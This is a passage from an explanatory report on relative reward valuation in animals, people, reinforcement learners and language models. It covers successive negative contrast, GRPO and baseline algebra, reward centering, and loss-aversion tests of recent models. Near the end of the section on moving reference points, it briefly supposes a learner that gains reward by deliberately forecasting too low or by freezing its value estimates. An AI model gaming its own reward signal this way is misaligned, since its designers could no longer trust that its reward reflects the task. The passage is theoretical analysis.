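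The curves for the narrow ranges weren't pieces of the curve for the full range, and the bend moved when the range changed, so the monkeys weren't judging juice by its absolute amount alone. But they usually didn't adapt completely either, since the curve shifted and stretched only part of the way to fit the new range. Bujold and colleagues conclude that rewards from weeks earlier still affected the animals' choices. They suggest that a monkey compares juice with the whole range it has come to expect, and that the single reference point of prospect theory may be a by-product of this. There were only three animals, and one came closer to full adaptation than the others, so we can't tell from this study how typical any particular degree of adaptation is.

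### Successive negative contrast

The oldest evidence that animals judge rewards relatively comes from experiments in which a reward got worse. In 1928 Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkeys ate lettuce when they had seen lettuce hidden, but when they had expected banana, they often left the lettuce untouched and kept searching.

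Leo Crespi showed in 1942 that rats respond to a food reward partly according to what they received before. His rats ran down an alley to reach food, and some received 256 small pieces while others received 16. When Crespi cut the larger reward to 16 pieces, those rats slowed until they ran more slowly than the rats that had always received 16. Psychologists call this *successive negative contrast*. It also affects how much rats drink. After several days with a strong sugar solution, rats drink less of a weak one than rats that have only had the weak one, though their intake usually recovers within days.

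The comparison with animals that always had the small reward is essential because a learner with absolute rewards would also slow down after a cut from 10 to 2, as its value estimate fell. But with ordinary updating the estimate would fall towards 2 and stop there, so the learner would never do worse than one that had always received 2. In the simple moving-reference model, the felt value of the smaller reward is 2 − 10 = −8 at first, and returns to zero as the reference point falls. This matches both the drop and the recovery in rats. Frustration could also produce this pattern, by driving the animal to search elsewhere or to avoid the place where the reward had been.

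Crespi also reported the opposite effect: rats switched to a larger reward ran faster than rats that had always received it. Later researchers found this harder to reproduce, perhaps partly because an animal already running close to its top speed cannot run much faster.

Not every species shows negative contrast. Mauricio Papini, a comparative psychologist, has compared experiments on many kinds of animals. Rats, opossums and human infants show it, while goldfish, toads and turtles generally don't. After a cut in reward, the goldfish, toads and turtles carry on as before or reduce their responses gradually, but not below the level of animals that always had the small reward. Papini has proposed that the mammals' reaction comes from an emotional mechanism that evolved after their ancestors separated from those of the other groups.

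The absence of contrast in turtles is difficult to confirm, because a reduction in reward that matters to a rat may not matter much to a turtle. An experimenter needs to show at least that the turtle responds differently to the two rewards before the change. Some non-mammals do show contrast. Esteban Freidin and colleagues reported it in starlings in 2009, and other researchers have reported it in honeybees. Either these animals evolved the effect separately from mammals, or it doesn't require a mammal's emotions.

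A species could also value rewards relatively without showing negative contrast. Bavard and Palminteri cite evidence that mammals, birds and insects all value an option differently depending on its alternatives. This requires an animal to compare options it has met in the same context, whereas negative contrast requires it to remember an earlier reward and respond less to the one that replaces it. The results with goldfish and toads are therefore evidence against a universal reaction to disappointment, but only weak evidence against relative value in general.

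### Why relative value might have evolved

One proposed reason is the limited firing range of neurons, which Brochard and colleagues used to explain how loss aversion adapts. Random noise hides small differences in a neuron's firing, so if its range has to cover every reward from nothing to €100, an extra €1 may be lost in the noise. If it covers only €0 to €2, the same €1 is easier to detect. According to the *efficient coding* hypothesis, brains devote their limited range to the rewards that are likely at the moment. This predicts that animals will become more sensitive to small differences when the range of rewards narrows, and less sensitive when it widens. The dopamine neurons in the 2005 experiment behaved this way.

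Efficient coding explains why people might learn a 10-cent pair nearly as well as a €1 pair, but it doesn't by itself predict mistakes in the transfer test. A brain that stored each rescaled value together with its range could convert it back into money. It would make the mistakes only if it lost some of the information about the range, perhaps because storing it takes memory. An average ω of about 0.5 would fit a brain that keeps part of that information.

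In 2007, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed a related explanation concerning happiness. They compare evolution to an employer designing an incentive scheme in which happiness is the reward. The scheme has two limits. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't tell apart options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 100 and people don't notice differences of less than 5. Over a lifetime, a forager's daily catch might vary between 0 and 1,000 calories, but this season it lies between 400 and 500. An extra 40 calories would add only 4 points of happiness on a fixed scale covering the whole lifetime, too few to notice, but 40 points on a scale covering only this season's catch.

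In Rayo and Becker's model, the best design makes happiness most sensitive around a benchmark, which is the most accurate forecast of what the person can achieve. The benchmark should move with the person's own past success and that of their peers, because both help predict what is possible. In the simplest version, happiness is at its maximum above the benchmark and at its minimum below it, which closely resembles the goal signal of Molinaro and Collins.

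Relative feelings may also help with learning itself, a possibility that simulations by Dubey and colleagues support. Blain and Rutledge describe a proposal that mood tracks whether an environment is getting better or worse, which would help an animal adjust its expectations. This predicts that happiness should respond to errors only when they are useful for learning, as it mostly did in their racing game.

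Rayo and Becker's model predicts that once a person knows their circumstances have changed permanently, their benchmark should shift and their happiness should return to normal. The panel studies of marriage fit this prediction fairly well, but those of disability don't. The model could account for the disability results if a disability causes continuing harm, such as pain, and natural selection favored people who didn't get used to such harm. Efficient coding makes no clear prediction about disability, because it concerns how finely a brain can distinguish rewards, and a person could distinguish rewards well while being unhappy with all of them.

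## What is relative in a fixed-reward learner

A fixed-reward learner gives an outcome the same reward every time, but the signals that change its behaviour are mostly differences. A prediction error is the difference between what the learner got and what it predicted. Engineers who train language models often compare rewards more directly, by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question. Only some of these comparisons affect what the learner ends up preferring, and a little algebra is usually enough to work out which.

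### Why a baseline adds nothing on average

Many learners, including language models in training, adjust their policy directly instead of first estimating the value of every action. In the *policy gradient* method, the learner tries an action, sees the return, and makes that action more likely in proportion to the return. Suppose the policy depends on one adjustable number, θ, and let the "slope" of a quantity be how fast it changes as θ increases. If the learner takes action a, which had probability π(a), and gets a return R, it changes θ in proportion to:

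R × (slope of π(a)) / π(a)

Dividing by π(a) makes up for the fact that the learner tries likely actions more often.

Baseline subtraction replaces R with R − B, where B might be the average return so far. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), an analysis of how researchers train language models to reason, sets out the standard proof that B makes no difference on average, as long as it doesn't depend on which action the learner took. To find the average effect of B, multiply its contribution for each action by the probability of that action, and add up the results:

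Σ π(a) × B × (slope of π(a)) / π(a) = B × Σ (slope of π(a)) = B × (slope of 1) = 0

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the slopes. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely.

For example, suppose a learner goes left with probability 0.7, for a return of 10, and right with probability 0.3, for a return of 8. Raising θ makes left more likely and right less likely by the same amount, so the slopes are 1 and −1.

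| Action taken | Change in θ with no baseline | Change in θ with B = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Left (probability 0.7, return 10) | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| Right (probability 0.3, return 8) | −26.7 | 3.3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Left is better, but without a baseline every trip to the right pushes the learner further towards the right, and only the average over many trips corrects this. With a baseline of 9, trips in either direction push it towards the left. The average change is 2 with or without the baseline, but with it the learner needs far fewer trips to learn to go left.

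### Scoring answers against each other

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, uses a baseline of this kind to train language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it to save computing power. In the usual method at the time, engineers trained a second network, about as large as the language model itself, to predict returns and so provide a baseline. With GRPO, the model instead writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in that paper), and the group's average score is the baseline. The training signal for each answer is:

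signal = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers, and a checker scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the signals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the scores were 101, 100, 100 and 101 instead, the mean would rise to 100.5, but the standard deviation and the signals would stay the same.

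Scoring within a group is now common. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on training language models to act as agents. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model built for coding and other long tasks, describes training on each attempt's reward minus the mean reward of all attempts at the same problem. The method also suits *reward models*, networks that score answers when no automatic checker exists. *DeepSeekMath* notes that engineers typically train these on comparisons between answers to the same question. Such comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the overall level is arbitrary.

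The signal for a correct answer depends on the other answers in its group. It is +1.73 if the other three are wrong, but only +0.58 if two of them are also correct. This resembles how people judge an outcome against its alternatives, but it doesn't by itself mean that the model is learning a goal other than giving correct answers.

The proof about baselines doesn't quite apply to a group mean, because the mean includes the score it is subtracted from. But in a group of G answers, a score minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the score minus the mean of the other answers. In the group of four, a correct answer scores 1 and the others average 1/3, so the difference is 2/3, and three quarters of that is 1/2, the same as 1 − 0.5. The mean of the other answers doesn't depend on the answer in question, so it is a valid baseline. The factor of (G − 1)/G only makes each step a little smaller,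 so subtracting the group mean doesn't change the aim of training.

Dividing by the standard deviation, however, works much like range adaptation, because scores of 100, 0, 0 and 100 give the same signals as 1, 0, 0 and 1. This is harmless for a single question, because more correct answers are still better. But a model uses the same network for every question, so a change that helps with one can hurt another. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because scores on those questions vary least, and recommends omitting the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a very small number can make training unstable.

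Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, examine what the division does when answers are either right or wrong. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Without the division, the training objective is the average of p over all questions. With the division and large groups, the objective becomes the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result they credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. This quantity rises with p, more than twice as fast at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5.

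The designer's choice of how to rescale the scores can affect which model is best. For example, a change to the model might raise its success rate on one question from 50 to 60 percent and lower it on another from 10 to 3 percent. The sum of the two success rates goes up by 3 percentage points, so training without the division would favour the change. The transformed scores go up by 0.20 for the first question and down by 0.30 for the second, so training with the division would oppose it.

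A group in which all the answers get the same score gives no training signal, whether the answers are all correct or all wrong. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would give no signal on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates. Training still favours success over failure, though. If the model starts making mistakes on a problem it used to solve every time, its groups will again contain both right and wrong answers, and training will push it back towards the right ones.

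### Subtracting a running average

The learner can also subtract a running average, as people do in the simple model of hedonic adaptation. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied learners that subtract a running average of their rewards from each reward before learning from it. These learners move the average a fraction of the way towards each new reward, which is the same update rule as for the reference point b.

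Centering rewards, which means subtracting the average reward from each one, removes a large constant from the value estimates. Suppose a learner cycles through three states, A, B and C, and gets a reward of 3 each time it moves from A to B and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true values of A, B and C are about 101.01, 99.00 and 100.00. Nearly all of each value is the same constant, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which doesn't help compare states. A learner that starts with estimates of zero has to learn that constant separately for every state, and small errors in it can hide the differences between states. After centering, the values are about 1.01, −1.00 and 0.00.

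Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, so the differences between values don't change. Naik and colleagues found that standard learners did much worse on problems with such a constant added, whereas learners with centered rewards were unaffected. Centering also helped on problems without the added constant. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that it increased the rate of reward on simulated robot tasks, with average improvements of 9 to 158 percent.

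Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the task never ends, or ends at a time the learner can't affect. Suppose a learner in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the exit. A five-step route totals −5 and an eight-step route −8, so the learner takes the shorter one. If a designer adds 2 to every reward, the totals become +5 and +8, and the learner earns more by taking longer to exit. Naik and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks that never end.

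Their learner also doesn't account for how its own choices change the average. When it compares two actions, it subtracts the same average from both rewards, so future adaptation to a large reward doesn't count against choosing it. A person who foresees adaptation might take it into account.

### Happiness as prediction error

If learners compare rewards with expectations, they might have something like hedonic adaptation even when their reward has no reference point. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed that a learner's happiness at each step is its prediction error, while its reward corresponds to pleasure. They set aside whether such a learner consciously feels anything.

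One of their reasons is that happiness shouldn't depend on an arbitrary constant. If happiness were reward, a designer could make a learner much happier by adding 100 to every reward, although its problem and its best choices would stay the same. The prediction error doesn't have this fault once the learner has adjusted. Adding c to every reward eventually adds c/(1 − γ) to both value estimates in the prediction error, so the total change is:

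c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = c − c = 0

Their definition divides happiness into a *payout*, which is the reward minus the reward the learner expected, and *good news*, which is any improvement in what it expects later. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight just before an announcement that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. A learner can also be unhappy while its rewards keep rising, if each increase signals something terrible to come.

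A learner can get more than it expected because it was lucky or because it was too pessimistic. If it knows its environment perfectly, it is never too pessimistic, and its good and bad luck cancel out on average. Daswani and Leike prove that the expected happiness of such a learner is zero. This follows because a correct value estimate equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the difference between them is zero. In the example of the three-year job, the learner's happiness would be zero from the fourth run onwards, however high the salary.

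This could explain the hedonic treadmill. After a marriage or a raise, people would feel better until they had learned to expect their new circumstances. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that it doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others. It also predicts too much adaptation. Someone who has been disabled for seven years has had plenty of time to learn what to expect, yet the panel studies found that satisfaction recovered very little.

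Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from the phone game in which players chose between gambles and certain rewards. They excluded players whose ratings never varied, which left 17,658. On average, players' ratings correlated at 0.56 with the happiness the definition predicted. The correlation was 0.60 for the equation of Rutledge and colleagues, whose weights were fitted to other people's ratings, and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is just recent reward. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The average outcome in the game was close to zero, so a player's prediction errors were nearly the same as the rewards. The later experiment with racing cars separated prediction errors from rewards better, but its results don't quite fit the definition either, since the size of a prize hardly affected players' happiness.

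Under this definition, a learner still chooses actions to maximize its return, and its happiness is a by-product. If it tried to maximize happiness instead, it could do so by never updating its value estimates. Suppose its rewards are never below 0, γ is 0.9, and all its value estimates are fixed at −10. Even a reward of 0 then gives an error of 0 − 9 + 10 = 1, so it is happy at every step. But with the same estimate for everything, it has no basis for choosing one action over another. Daswani and Leike remark that an agent which tries to maximize its own happiness "is no longer a reinforcement learner", although Gershman has since proposed expected prediction error as a goal for agents.

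### What the learner stores

What a learner retains from relative signals can also affect its choices. Suppose a learner practises with two pairs of options. The options in the first pair pay 10 and 8, and those in the second pay 4 and 2. The learner then has to choose between the option that pays 8 and the one that pays 4, without further practice.

| Option | Stored value | Stored advantage over its pair's average | Stored advantage over the average of all four |
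|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 | 10 | +1 | +4 |
| Pays 8 | 8 | −1 | +2 |
| Pays 4 | 4 | +1 | −2 |
| Pays 2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Choice between 8 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose a learner is trained on two pairs of options, one worth 10 and 8 and the other worth 4 and 2, and then has to choose between the 8 and the 4. A learner that stores absolute values picks the 8, even if it learned those values from prediction errors. A learner that stores only each option's advantage over its pair's average picks the 4, because it stored the 4 as +1 and the 8 as −1. If it also stored the two averages, 9 and 3, it could add them back and pick the 8.

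Policy-gradient learners can make this mistake even without a baseline. A simple one might store a number called a *preference* for each option and choose between two options with probabilities that depend only on the difference between their preferences. If all the preferences start at zero, practice on average raises the preference for the better option in a pair by as much as it lowers the other. The size of the change depends on the difference between the two rewards, which is 2 in both pairs, so the learner ends up with the same preferences for 4 and 2 as for 10 and 8. If it has learned to choose the better option in each pair 90 percent of the time, it will choose 4 over 8 just as often.

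This learner has a fixed reward but still shows a relative value bias like the one people show in transfer tests. It can correct the bias because the bias is in its stored preferences rather than its reward. If it keeps choosing between the options worth 8 and 4 and receives the rewards, it will come to prefer the 8. A learner whose reward was 1 for the better option of the original pair and 0 for the worse would keep choosing the 4 however much it practised.

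The comparison with language models is loose, because a language model doesn't store a separate number for each answer. But GRPO leaves out the same information. If engineers train a model on two prompts separately, the signals don't show that answers to one prompt scored 9 on average and answers to the other scored 3. Engineers could supply this information by training the model to pick a prompt and then answer it, and scoring all the attempts together, as in the last column of the table. An answer worth 8 would then get a positive signal and an answer worth 4 a negative one.

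### When a moving reference changes choices

Suppose now that a designer builds hedonic adaptation into the reward itself, as in the simple model. At each step the learner gets x − b, where x is the external outcome and b is a reference point that then moves a fraction η of the way towards x. Suppose also that the learner takes full account of how its choices will move b. In the simplest case, it would have the same preferences as a learner rewarded with x alone. For instance, it wouldn't avoid luxuries just because it would get used to them.

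Let X be the discounted sum of all the outcomes, x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …, and let Y be the same sum for the reference points. The learner's return is then X − Y. The rule for moving the reference point is:

next b = (1 − η)b + ηx

Multiply this rule by 1 for the first step, by γ for the second, by γ² for the third, and so on, then add everything up. The right-hand side becomes (1 − η)Y + ηX. The left-hand side is the discounted sum of the reference points from the second one onwards, which is (Y − b₀)/γ. So:

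(Y − b₀)/γ = (1 − η)Y + ηX

Y = (b₀ + γηX) / (1 − γ(1 − η))

Subtracting Y from X gives the return:

X − Y = X × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − η)) − b₀/(1 − γ(1 − η))

The last term depends only on where the reference point started, so it is the same for every policy. The first term is X multiplied by a positive constant. Ranking policies by X − Y therefore gives the same order as ranking them by X. If outcomes are random, the same holds for the averages.

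With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the constant is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.092. A permanent rise of 1 in x is therefore worth 100 to a learner rewarded with x and only 9.2 to one that adapts. But the value of every other change in x shrinks by the same factor, including temporary ones. A rise of 50 that lasts one step gives the adapting learner a reward of 50 at the time, but it also raises the reference point by 5, and the discounted negative rewards that follow add up to −45.4. The total is 4.6, exactly half the value of the permanent rise, which is the same ratio as for the learner that doesn't adapt.

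A learner can adapt almost completely and still choose exactly as if it didn't adapt at all. The same is true of a learner that foresees only part of its adaptation, because it also values every outcome at a constant fraction of x. Four changes to the assumptions break this result.

The first is a penalty that doesn't fade. Suppose the learner has to make an effort worth −20, once, to get the permanent rise of 1, and that effort has no effect on the reference point. Without adaptation, the rise is worth 100 − 20 = 80, so the learner makes the effort. With adaptation, it is worth 9.2 − 20 = −10.8, so the learner doesn't. Adaptation can also change the choice when goods fade at different speeds. At η = 0.01, a permanent rise of 1 is worth about 50. If a person adapts at that rate to time with friends and at η = 0.1 to pay, a rise of 1 in time with friends is worth more to them than a rise of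 3 in pay, which is worth 27.5. A learner with a fixed reward that counted pay and friends equally would choose the pay. Some economists make this argument about people who work too much. It depends on one source of happiness fading faster than another, because the choice would stay the same if both faded equally fast.

Loss aversion also breaks the result, because it gives negative rewards more weight than positive ones. Suppose x rises by 1, stays there for ten steps, and then returns to 0, with no discounting. The learner's reward starts at 1 and shrinks as b rises, totaling 6.5 over the ten steps. When x falls, b is 0.65, and the negative rewards that follow add up to −6.5, so the episode sums to 0. If λ is 2, the negative part doubles and the episode sums to −6.5, which is worse for the learner than if x had never risen.

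The following table gives the values with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1.

| Change in x | Reward x | Reward x − b | Reward x − b, with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise of 1 for ten steps | 9.6 | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| One-off payment of 50 | 50 | 4.6 | −40.8 |
| Permanent rise of 1 | 100 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The order is the same for the first two rewards. With loss aversion, the learner still wants the permanent rise, because it never involves a loss, but would rather have no rise than either temporary one. A λ just above 1.16 is enough to turn the learner against the ten-step rise. The published averages of 1.955 and 1.31 are above this level, while the estimate of 1.07 from equal-sized gambles is below it, so the disagreement over the size of human loss aversion matters here. Other curves, such as the S-shaped one in prospect theory, can also change the order of the options, because the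 derivation requires the reward to be a straight-line function of x − b.

The result also fails if the learner stops counting rewards before a higher reference point has reduced them. Suppose the three-year job pays 4, 6 and 8, the reference point starts at 0, η is 0.1, there is no discounting, and nothing after the third year counts. The rewards are then 4, 5.6 and 7.04, a total of 16.64. If the pay instead falls from 8 to 6 to 4, the rewards are 8, 5.2 and 2.68, a total of 15.88. This learner prefers the rising wage, as people do, even without loss aversion. High pay in the first year raises the reference point and reduces the rewards in the next two years, whereas high pay in the last year reduces only later rewards, which don't count. Designers often train learners in episodes that end at a fixed point, so a moving reference could easily have this effect in practice.

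The derivation assumes that only x can move the reference point. If the learner could lower b by 1 without changing x, it would gain 9.2, as much as from a permanent rise of 1 in x. A learner whose reference point was its own forecast might do this by deliberately forecasting too low, much like the happy pessimist with its value estimates fixed at −10.

### Putting the reference point in the state

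A theorist can make the reference point b part of the state, like hunger or last year's pay. The reward x − b then follows a fixed rule, and the adapting learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner with a slightly larger state space. Gershman notes that this works even for an agent that chooses its own goals, since a theorist can rewrite its whole decision problem as a standard one with a larger state. He prefers to keep the choice of goals separate because an agent that has settled on a goal can plan in a much smaller set of states.

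Under this redescription, algorithms that work for fixed rewards also work with a moving reference, provided the learner can observe b or infer it from its own history, so no theorem about reinforcement learning rules out humanlike adaptation.

But the redescription doesn't make the two kinds of learner equivalent. For example, suppose the earlier loss-averse learner, with λ = 2, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, can choose between an x of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 permanently, and an x of 0 from the start.

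| Reference point at the start | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | −4.5 | 0 | Refuse |
| b = 1 | −16.6 | −18.3 | Accept |

A learner used to 0 refuses the offer, while one used to 1 accepts it to delay the drop. The external outcomes are the same in both rows. A learner whose reward at each step depended only on x would have to make the same choice in both, whatever reward it attached to 1 and 0, so an observer could tell from these choices that the reference point matters. If λ were 1, the learner would accept both times, and the observer couldn't distinguish it from a learner that doesn't adapt.

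A designer who adds a reference point b to the state must still choose whether b is an average of past outcomes, the status quo or recent expectations. Suppose a worker is promised a $5,000 raise and gets only $2,000. Her reward is +2,000 if b is her old salary and −3,000 if b is the salary she expected. It is an empirical question which of these is closer to how she feels.

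## Tests of relative valuation in language models

Language models have no neurons with limited firing rates and no evolutionary past, and their developers don't deliberately give them a reference point. If they still judge outcomes relative to one, as people do, relative valuation may have a cause that isn't specific to brains. But these models learn from human writing, so they could also have picked up the pattern there.

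In most of the tests, researchers describe an experiment in a *prompt*, the text that a model responds to, and treat the model's answers like those of a human participant. The model has finished training, so the dollars it wins or loses don't change its internal settings, as a reward in reinforcement learning would. It learns about the options only by reading the record of past results, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

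### Slot machines in fixed pairs

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran a text version of the transfer test in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, describing eight slot machines to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70B. The machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After seeing each pair five times, the models chose between machines from different pairs. Every prompt listed all the earlier payouts from both machines in each pair, so the models had enough information to work out which machine paid more.

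The most informative choices are between the better machine of a poor pair and the worse machine of a richer pair, such as the $18 and $21 machines. The table shows how often each model chose the machine that paid more. The $3 columns average three such choices.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 apart | GPT-4 Turbo, $15 apart | Llama-2-70B, $3 apart | Llama-2-70B, $15 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
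| Plain record of payouts | 14% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Record stating how much more or less each machine paid than its partner | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Each payout on a separate line | 82% | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Request to rate feelings about both machines first | 26% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Request to estimate both payouts first | 92% | 100% | 84% | 97% |

Given a plain record, GPT-4 Turbo showed a relative value bias when the machines' payouts differed by $3, but rarely when they differed by $15. People in the original human experiment had sometimes preferred the worse machine even at $15. Llama-2-70B chose roughly at random when the difference was small. Stating the comparisons made both models worse, while asking them to estimate the payouts first almost removed the bias. The models could therefore work out absolute values and act on them, but often didn't unless the prompt asked for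 an estimate.

Repeating past choices may explain much of the human bias, but it can't explain these results, because the record didn't show the model which machines it had chosen in earlier rounds. Hayes and colleagues also reject the idea that the models rewarded themselves for reaching a goal, because language models have no goals of their own. This argument is weaker, since a model might, for example, count how often each machine had paid more than its partner, which would favour the $18 machine without any inner reward.

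*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports 1,200 runs of four models on five tasks. Adding explicit comparisons to the prompt raised the models' average accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6 to 81.5 percent but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1 to 73.4 percent. Bavard and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in people.

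The researchers measured the bias by checking whether the models chose the option with the higher relative value more often than a perfect maximizer would. The models did so in two of the five tasks with the plain prompt and in four with the comparisons. In the remaining task, a perfect maximizer would choose that option 97 percent of the time, which left almost no room to detect a bias.

One task suggests that the models kept something like a count of how often each machine paid more than its partner. One machine paid $27 four times out of five and $12 otherwise, for an average of $24. Its partner always paid $26, so the first machine paid less on average but more in 80 percent of comparisons. People sometimes prefer such a machine, and the models tended to as well.

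Hayes and colleagues fitted the models' choices with a mixture of relative and absolute value like the one Bavard and colleagues used for people. The average weight on relative value, ω, was 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons, against about 0.5 in the human study (which used a slightly different scale). Even these small weights can cause mistakes. In the eight-machine task, payouts ranged over about $27, so a difference of $3 counts for 3/27, or 0.11, on the absolute scale, while being the better machine of a pair counts for 1 on the relative scale. If the better machine of one pair pays $3 less than the worse machine of another, the mixture still values it more highly when ω > 0.11 × (1 − ω), or ω > 0.10. For a difference of $9, ω would have to exceed 0.25, and for $15, 0.36. This fits the way GPT-4 Turbo's bias faded as the difference grew.

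These four models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have long since replaced them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) ran a related test on 20 more recent models and 360 people, giving them either the odds of each option or only a list of 20 or 100 past payouts. The results depended on whether the developer had trained the model to work through problems step by step, as with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, or mainly for conversation, as with GPT-4.1. The leading reasoning models chose in much the same way from a list as from stated odds, but the conversational models changed their choices a great deal, and smaller reasoning models that anyone can download changed theirs considerably.

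This experiment had no fixed pairs or transfer test, so it doesn't show whether the relative value bias has disappeared. It does make a smaller bias likely in the leading reasoning models, because they seem to work out the average payout from the record without being prompted, which removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Losses and risky choices

Loss aversion in language models appears to have declined over time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave each of four OpenAI models 90 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble, repeated this 30 times per model, and compared the results with those of 747 people. The average λ was 2.72 for GPT-3.5, lower for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which would mean that GPT-4.1 gave losses about half the weight of gains.

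The last figure is probably too precise. The researchers' model didn't allow λ below 0.5, so an average of 0.57 means most of GPT-4.1's runs were close to the limit. The newer models also chose more consistently, and consistent choices can fit many values of λ. Suppose a model always accepts an even chance of winning £10 or losing £8, and always rejects the bet when the loss is £12. If it weighs amounts in proportion to their size, its λ could be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.25.

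In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found values of λ closer to 1 in more recent models. They gave nine models choices between a sure amount and an even gamble, with stakes between £0.20 and £12. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people and Brown and colleagues' average of 1.955. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 percent when it had the lower one. When the expected values were equal, most of the models usually took the sure amount, a preference for certainty that doesn't require giving losses extra weight.

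Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, selected because people tend not to maximize their expected payoff on them. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximizer, while the conversational models' choices correlated below 0.5. Neither group closely resembled people, and the highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42.

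Describing the same gambles in terms of gains or losses can shift a person's reference point. This change in wording hardly affected the leading reasoning models. It affected the conversational models more than it affected people, so their sensitivity to wording wasn't simply a copy of the human one.

Ge and colleagues advise against relying on λ alone. When both options involve only losses, λ multiplies the value of both, so raising it has the same effect as making choices more consistent. Their standard version of prospect theory produced a λ of 1,000 for several reasoning models, but we can infer little from this about how those models treat losses.

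### Ratings of how outcomes would feel

Marks and Vollberg also asked their models to rate how happy or unhappy they would feel about each outcome, from −50 to +50. They used the same nine models and a tenth, Llama 3.1 405B before it was trained to follow instructions. For each of the nine, they simulated 30 participants by giving the model 30 separate series of questions, each randomly selected and ordered.

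When the models rated one outcome at a time, the amount of money had little effect on their ratings, and whether it was a gain or a loss mattered much more. The models' exponents in prospect theory's value function were between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with the usual 0.88 for people's choices. With an exponent of 0.2, a gain ten times as large raises the rating by only 58 percent.

Eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 the highest possible rating, on average, but rated losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom of the scale. It rated gains of £2 or less about four times as strongly as equally small losses. People who did the same task in an earlier study rated gains and losses with about equal intensity. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated small losses more intensely than small gains but did the opposite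 for amounts above about £2.

Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated outcomes with their own earlier ratings in the prompt, or rated all the outcomes in a single list. The following table gives the ratings implied by the curves fitted to Kimi K2.5.

| How Kimi K2.5 rated the outcomes | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
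| With earlier ratings in the prompt | 11 | 40 | −13 | −42 |
| All in one list | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

In the list, a £10 gain was rated about nine times as high as a £1 gain, and losses now counted slightly more than gains. The rating of the £1 gain fell from 18 to 5 when larger amounts were also shown. This is relative valuation because the rating depends on what else is available, as in range adaptation. It isn't hedonic adaptation, which would require the rating to fade while circumstances stayed the same.

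GPT-5 nano's ratings also became close to proportional in the list, with an exponent of 0.98. List ratings call for caution, because a list might lead a model to spread its numbers evenly or to repeat each amount as its rating. Marks and Vollberg checked for repeated amounts and other suspicious answers and found a non-negligible number only in GPT-5 nano's list ratings. Removing them didn't change the overall result. When the models gave ratings one at a time with their earlier answers in view, the exponents still rose, from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56. This is better evidence, because the form of the answer stayed the same. A second experiment, on rising and falling share prices, produced the same pattern.

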